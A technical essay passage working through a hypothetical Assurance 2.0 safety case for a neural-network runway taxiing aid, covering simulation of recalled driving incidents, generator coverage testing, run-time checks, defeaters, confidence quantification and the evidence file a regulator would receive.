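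The recalled software is an unusually good test of a world model because its failures on the road are known. Engineers can recreate each incident in simulation and run the recalled software. The simulation has reproduced the failure if the software drives into the water or the construction zone again, and is missing something that mattered if the software stops safely. The engineers must not have used these incidents to adjust the model, and a small number of incidents can support only a modest claim. If the simulation reproduced all of 20 independent incidents, it could still miss up to 14% of such failures, at 95% confidence.

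Engineers can then vary the speed, traffic and position of the cones to check whether the repaired software can handle more than the original incident. They also need to repeat their other tests. DoNews describes research by teams at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training that makes a driving model safer in some situations makes it less safe in others.

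## A worked safety argument for the runway generator

If improving a network in one situation can make it worse in another, every update needs new evidence. The taxiing aid below therefore relies on a certificate, whose coverage evidence can remain valid after the network changes. The aid and its thresholds are invented for illustration, and a real applicant would have to derive thresholds from the aircraft's hazards.

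### The aid and its top claim

The aid steers a light aircraft along a 200-metre stretch of one runway at 5 metres per second, with a pilot on board. It has a wing camera, a perception network and the steering rule from the aircraft that Katz and colleagues verified. The pilot may switch it on only in daylight, on dry tarmac, with the sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft must also be within 5 metres of the centreline and 5 degrees of its direction. The operator plans to update the network four times a year.

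Before each steering command, a run-time check looks for a generated image that closely matches the camera image. If it finds none, the aid centres the nosewheel, brakes and hands control to the pilot. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft needs 12.5 metres to stop. If its nose points 10 degrees outwards, it moves 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. The certificate must therefore show that the aircraft stays within 7.5 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction, so that every stop ends inside the runway's 10-metre limit.

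The top claim is:

> On at most 1 run in 500 within this domain, the aircraft goes more than 10 metres from the centreline while the aid is steering or stopping it.

The safety argument depends on four claims: the certificate is correct for the generated images and those close to them, the generator is adequate, the aircraft moves as the proof assumes, and the verification software works. The safety team allows 1 run in 1,000 for images that the generator does not cover and another 1 in 1,000 for unexpected motion.

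This is a modest target. If each flight hour included one such run, a failure rate of 1 in 500 would exceed even the aviation limit of 1 in 1,000 for minor failure conditions. The aid would still need the pilot's supervision or another safeguard.

The argument follows Assurance 2.0, a method described in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). The supporting claims must together guarantee the claim above them. If they only make it likely, the argument is missing something. A "side-claim" states the conditions under which the step from the supporting claims to the claim above is valid. Here, the side-claim is that the steering obeys its commands and that the aircraft runs exactly the network that the team verified. The second condition needs its own evidence. Burton and Herd (2023) point out in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*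 that the hardware in the vehicle may calculate with different precision, or engineers may have pruned the network to fit it.

### Evidence for each claim

The last five rows of the table together make up generator adequacy.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance threshold | Who produces it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Proof over all permitted starting states and latent values | Aircraft stays within 7.5 m and 10 degrees, with no undecided cells | Verification team | A simulated run that breaks either limit |
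| Aircraft motion | Logs of ordinary taxi runs | No step outside the proof's allowance in 4,093 runs | Flight-test team | Logs showing that more than 1 run in 1,000 breaks the allowance |
| Verification software | Networks with planted faults, and a second tool | Every fault found, and agreement on every cell | Tool supplier and a separate team | A failure in a cell that the tool called safe |
| Coverage by state and condition | Photographs from 408 separate days | Every frame within 0.6 of an image generated for its state | Flight-test team, with an assessor present | Enough uncovered days to show a rate above 1% |
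| State faithfulness | Painted lines in 1,000 generated images, compared with camera geometry | Lines within 0.5 m and 1 degree of the right place | Separate test team | A generated image that shows the wrong state |
| Proof margin | The image distance that the proof allows | At least 0.7 | Verification team | An unacceptable answer within that distance |
| Independent validation data | Dates, access logs and a frozen copy of the generator | No shared days, and no access before the freeze | Independent assessor | A record of earlier access |
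| Validity over time | In-service coverage indicator and a log of changes | No breach and no unreviewed change | Operator | A breach, or a change that nobody reported |

#### Coverage

The team counts days instead of frames because one uncovered frame can remove the guarantee for a whole run. On each day, the pilot drives the stretch once straight and twice weaving, which gives 120 frames across the permitted distances and headings. The day counts as covered only if all 120 frames are covered.

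The weaving matters because errors may cluster in unusual positions. In the original experiment, the chosen generator's worst match to a training image was near the edge of the state space, where it drew the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

If all 408 days are covered, the team can be 98.3% confident that no more than 1% of such days contain an uncovered frame. The confidence level is 98.3% because the team divides a 5% total chance of error equally among three statistical limits, on coverage, missed warnings and aircraft motion. One uncovered day would not show that the true rate exceeds 1%, but the team would then need about 600 days in total to support the same claim.

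A single runway provides only 365 days of data a year, so even the clean test takes more than 13 months. The evidence for each lighting condition is weaker. If the days are split evenly among three kinds of light, the limit for each is about 3%. An operator that uses the aid mostly in low sun should rely on the 3% limit.

The team can repeat the proof for each of the four network updates a year, which is impossible with the drives. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 graphics-processor hours for their greyscale braking task, or about 43 days on a single processor.

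#### Margin and state faithfulness

The proof must allow a slightly larger image distance than the coverage test, because the team measures the aircraft's true state with some error. The required margin is

> proof margin ≥ coverage distance + largest change in a generated image within the survey error.

Verification tools can bound the last term because the generator's weights are known. If that bound is 0.1, a coverage distance of 0.6 requires a margin of 0.7. The best taxiing generator by Akinwande and colleagues had a root mean square error of 0.032 per pixel on unseen simulator frames, or a distance of about 0.36 over all 128 pixels. But that is a typical error, and the example requires a match for all 48,960 photographs from a real camera.

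To check state faithfulness, the test team uses the camera's position and lens to calculate where the painted lines should appear in the image. The benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* relies on a learned discriminator instead. Running the controller on both generated images and the simulator's own is also useful. Katz and colleagues did this from nine starting positions and got similar paths, although nine paths leave most states untested.

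#### Aircraft motion

Akinwande and colleagues formalise the taxiing task so that the aircraft follows its equations exactly, with no wind or tyre slip. The example's proof instead allows unexplained movement of up to 0.15 metres and 1 degree every second. If 4,093 independent taxi runs stay within this allowance, the team can be 98.3% confident that at most 1 run in 1,000 breaks it. The runway's appearance does not matter for these runs, so they can come from many aircraft at different airports.

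A run-time monitor could add protection. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X (2025)* describes how to derive from a formal model a formula that compares values before and after each control step. Software can evaluate the formula during operation to check whether a neural controller stays within proven limits. A similar formula could check whether the aircraft's measured speed and change of heading stay within the limits the proof allows.

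### Defeaters and responses

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases (2024)* describes undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think that the evidence itself is unreliable. In Assurance 2.0, any unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it.

*Defeater Cards (2026)* recommends recording the reasoning behind each defeater, the assumptions used to judge it and its possible impact. This record matters most when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers need to check the reason.

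#### Validation images from the training flights

If the developer mixed the frames from all 408 days, trained the generator on nine-tenths of them and tested it on the rest, each test frame would have near-duplicates in the training set. This defeater would undermine the coverage result.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 0.1% of days are uncovered, the chance of a clean test on 408 separate days is 66%. If 2% are uncovered, the chance is 0.03%, so a clean result is about 2,500 times more likely at the lower rate. A generator that memorised its training days would pass the mixed test at either rate, so the factor for that test is close to 1. More frames from the same days would not change that. The team has to discard the result and collect photographs on new days.

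#### A latent range narrowed after results were seen

After Katz and colleagues narrowed their latent range, they checked that recall on the training images had not fallen significantly, but a safety case needs a stricter rule.

In the example, the verification team may change the range as often as it likes before the assessor releases the coverage photographs. After that, the coverage test, the proof and the run-time check must all use the final range. If the team chooses the range after seeing the photographs, it can no longer use them to test that range, and the assessor must ask for new ones.

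#### Rubber marks and wet surfaces that nobody recorded

Because wet tarmac is outside the domain, the generator does not have to cover it. But the crew must be able to recognise it, so the pilot confirms that the surface is dry before switching on the aid. The run-time check has to deal with a shower during the run.

Rubber marks are harder to exclude because they build up with every landing. The photographs should include some taken on days just before and after the airport cleans the runway. A mark that resembles a painted line would be the most dangerous, because the image might then match a generated image for the wrong position. The team can test this by laying dark mats beside the centreline. If the network steers wrongly and the check accepts the image, the defeater is correct and the aid has to change.

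Some doubt about unusual marks will remain even after a successful test. Bloomfield and Rushby call a residual risk "minor" if it is tolerable alone but could become intolerable in combination with others. The safety case should therefore count such risks as well as list them.

#### A replaced camera

If the camera is replaced with a different model, the coverage result no longer applies, and the aid must stay off until the team has repeated the test. If the replacement is the same model, a bench test may be enough. Suppose the bench test shows that the two cameras' processed images of the same scene never differ by more than 0.05. If the old camera's image of a scene was within 0.6 of a generated image, the new camera's image is within 0.65, so the proof needs a margin of 0.75 instead of 0.7. This shortcut works only if the team has a physical reason, such as the manufacturer's tolerances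 for the lens and sensor, to expect that the bench test includes the largest differences.

#### A generator tuned until the proof succeeds

Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on images alone and never tuned it to the controller or the proof. Training took less than a minute, so a less careful team could try more than 1,000 generators in a day and keep the one that was easiest to verify. That generator might well produce images that vary too little.

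A coverage test on unseen photographs protects against this if the team submits only one generator. If it can keep submitting new ones, one may eventually pass by luck. A generator that misses exactly 1% of days has a 1.7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 such generators passes is 28% if their results are independent. The assessor should limit the number of attempts in advance. Allowing for 20 would take 706 days of photographs instead of 408. The developer should also keep a log of every generator it tried to verify, including those that failed.

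### The run-time check and its errors

The check searches all permitted states and latent values for a generated image within 0.6 of the camera image. Any match it finds is genuine, because the computer can calculate the distance directly. A search that runs out of time can only cause a needless handover. The check misses an uncovered image if it matches one generated for a different state, as can happen when a rubber mark looks like a line.

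The example allows the check to miss 10% of the runs that contain an uncovered image and to interrupt 2% of the other runs needlessly. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 runs (1%) contained an uncovered image, the check would miss 10 of them and needlessly interrupt 198 of the other 9,900.

| Run | Check stops the aircraft | Check lets it continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an uncovered image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
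| All images covered | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The 10 missed runs are the 1 in 1,000 that the team allowed for images. The certificate gives no guarantee on these runs, but the network may still steer correctly. More than two-thirds of the handovers would be needless, so pilots might come to distrust the warning.

Even a 2% limit on needless handovers is hard to meet. With 40 images per run, the check can wrongly reject only about one covered image in 2,000. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested on TaxiNet rejected 17.9% of images, which would stop almost every run if the aircraft halted at the first rejection. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the 2% limit, the team could accept needless handovers on at most three of the 408 days.

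The 10% limit on misses is harder to support. To demonstrate it, the team needs 39 independent runs with uncovered images, and the check must reject the first such image in every run. If only 1% of days produce uncovered images, collecting 39 runs naturally would take more than ten years, so the team has to stage them with water, dark mats and dirt on the lens.

Burton and Herd discuss the same problem for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. They recommend dedicated tests, including some with synthetic and augmented data, but say that confidence in the results is limited because such inputs are rare and hard to define. In the runway example, the 39 staged runs test the check only on problems the team thought of, so whether it does as well with others is a matter of judgement.

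A run-time check may also share faults with the system it protects. Bloomfield and Rushby, in their work on the dependability of AI systems, distinguish guards that conventional methods can assure from guards that depend on learned perception. The check here depends on the generator, so if the generator swaps left and right, the check will accept its mistakes. A geofence, which uses conventional navigation to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area, would be much easier to assure. An aircraft with precise enough positioning should have one, and on a wide runway it might then have little need for an image-based certificate.

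### Stating confidence in the whole argument

The statistical limits do not account for every doubt. Burton and Herd divide uncertainty into a hierarchy of four levels and rate its severity at each level, on a scale from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. They define a high-confidence argument as one with only mild uncertainty at all four levels. The levels apply to the coverage claim as follows.

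| Level | Question about coverage | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomness in the world | How often does an uncovered image occur? | On at most 1% of days |
| 2. Confidence in the measurement | Could 408 clean days be luck? | 1.7% chance at most if the true rate exceeds 1%, so the uncertainty is mild |
| 3. Completeness of the evidence | Do those days represent the coming year? | Mild if traffic and markings stay the same, otherwise severe |
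| 4. Knowledge of the underlying structure | Does the team know everything that can change an image? | Possibly severe, because nobody can list every mark or reflection |

More photographs from similar days would improve only the second answer. Restricting the domain would help with the last two. Burton and Herd also recommend simpler operating conditions when an argument would otherwise not provide enough confidence.

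A confidence statement should therefore keep the statistics and the judgements apart. For the taxiing aid, it could read:

With 95% confidence, the aircraft goes more than 10 metres from the centreline on at most 1 run in 500. This assumes that the proof is correct, that future days are like the 408 test days, and that natural failures are as easy to detect as staged ones. The assessors consider the evidence about future days valid for one year and the evidence about natural failures weak. With no credit for the run-time check, the limit is about 1 run in 90.

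A regulator can see from the last sentence how much depends on the weakest evidence.

### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

Giving each claim a probability and multiplying them is a poor way to measure confidence in the argument, because the result depends on how the team draws the diagram. If the team is 95% confident in each of the eight claims in the evidence table, the product is 66%. If it deletes the claim about validity over time, the product rises to 70%, although the argument is now incomplete. If it keeps that claim but draws generator adequacy as one claim with 95% confidence instead of five, the product is 81%.

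Simple multiplication also assumes that the doubts are independent. A fault in the survey equipment could invalidate both the coverage result and the check on the proof margin. Without knowing how the doubts overlap, the team can say only that its confidence that all eight claims are true lies between 60% and 95%. It would be 60% if no two claims could be false together, and 95% if all eight doubts had a single cause.

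Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplication in the original version of their 2024 paper but have since abandoned it for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they take three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. Confidence in the conclusion ranges from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the claims relate to each other.

The highest figure applies when each of the three claims independently supports the same conclusion, so the argument fails only if all three fail. The certificate and a direct test of the aid are not independent in this way if both rely on the same days and the same survey equipment, because one mistake can invalidate both. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby combine two lines of evidence, with 95% and 90% confidence, to get 99.5%. If there is only 90% confidence that the two lines are independent and sufficient, the result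 falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the stronger line alone.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct when each one is conditional on the earlier claims. The calculation for the run-time check is valid because the 1% is the share of runs with an uncovered image, and the 10% is the share of those runs in which the check misses it.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases? (2024)* describes another way to summarise confidence, a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The taxiing aid might score five out of five, but the score would not show how much confidence each answer adds or whether the team overlooked a sixth defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute number on confidence in a safety case, but says that comparisons between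 arguments should be useful.

In Assurance 2.0, assessors estimate probabilities only after they have examined the logic and resolved the defeaters. A claim with very low confidence would fail the logical review, so high scores for other claims could not hide it.

One calculation is particularly useful for deciding where to spend effort. Let *p* be the probability that the argument is correct. Then

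> overall risk = *p* × risk if the argument is correct + (1 − *p*) × risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the risk is 0.2% per run if the argument is correct and 5% if it is wrong. If *p*, the probability that the argument is correct, is 95%, the overall risk is 0.44%, more than twice the claimed limit of 0.2%. Halving the claimed limit would reduce the overall risk only to about 0.35%, while raising *p* to 99% would reduce it to about 0.25%. In this example, checking for unrecorded rubber marks would probably improve safety more than collecting another year of ordinary photographs.

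### The evidence file for a regulator

The last column of the table shows which requirements already exist and which are new proposals. The existing ones are general, and applying them to a learned generator is a matter of interpretation. Aircraft applicants do not have to follow AMLAS, UL 4600 or the EU simulation rules for road vehicles, but an aviation authority could borrow from them.

A routine network update would require a new proof, a new comparison with the aircraft's hardware and a revised confidence statement, but the coverage report would remain valid. A new camera model or a retrained generator would require a new coverage report and a new test of the run-time check.

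| Item | Question answered | Minimum content | What triggers renewal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain description | Where and when may the pilot use the aid? | Place, light, surface and speed, and how the crew recognises each limit | New markings or permitted conditions | Expected in EASA's guidance; crew recognition of each limit proposed here |
| Generator record | Which images does the proof cover? | Weights, latent range, training dates and all versions tried | Any change to the generator or its range | EU simulation rules require stored versions; log of failed attempts proposed here |
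| Proof and assumptions | Does the aid behave acceptably on all covered images? | The theorem in plain words, its margin and any undecided cells | New network, generator or steering rule | DO-333 requires justified assumptions; margin tied to coverage proposed here |
| Tool evidence | Can the regulator trust the verification software? | Qualification data, planted faults and a second tool's results | New tool version or use | DO-178C and DO-330 cover qualification; second tool proposed here |
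| Hardware comparison | Does the aircraft run the network that the team verified? | Outputs of both versions on the same images, and the largest difference | New network or computer | EASA's guidance expects verification of the converted network |
| Coverage report | How often does the camera record an image without a close match? | Results by day, light and state, with every uncovered frame | New camera model, generator, latent range or condition | Proposed here |
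| State faithfulness report | Do generated images show the right position? | Line positions compared with camera geometry | New generator or camera position | Proposed here |
| Independence record | Could the developer have adapted the generator to the test? | Collection dates, access log and number of attempts | Every new coverage test | AMLAS hides verification data from developers; assessor's control of the photographs proposed here |
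| Motion report | Does the aircraft move as the proof assumes? | Taxi logs, wind and surface conditions, and largest deviations | New tyres, brakes or weight limits | DO-333 requires justified assumptions; thresholds proposed here |
| Run-time check report | How often does the check miss an uncovered image or stop needlessly? | Both error rates, with natural and staged cases shown separately | New generator, camera model or search method | Proposed here |
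| Defeater register | What could make the argument wrong? | Reasoning, response, severity and accepted doubts | New incident, objection or change | Proposed here |
| Confidence statement | How sure is the applicant, and why? | Statistical limits, judgements and the result without the weakest evidence | Any change to the items above | Proposed here |
| Monitoring plan | Is the argument still true in service? | Indicators, thresholds, delays and responses | A breach, or a yearly review | UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators; coverage indicator proposed here |
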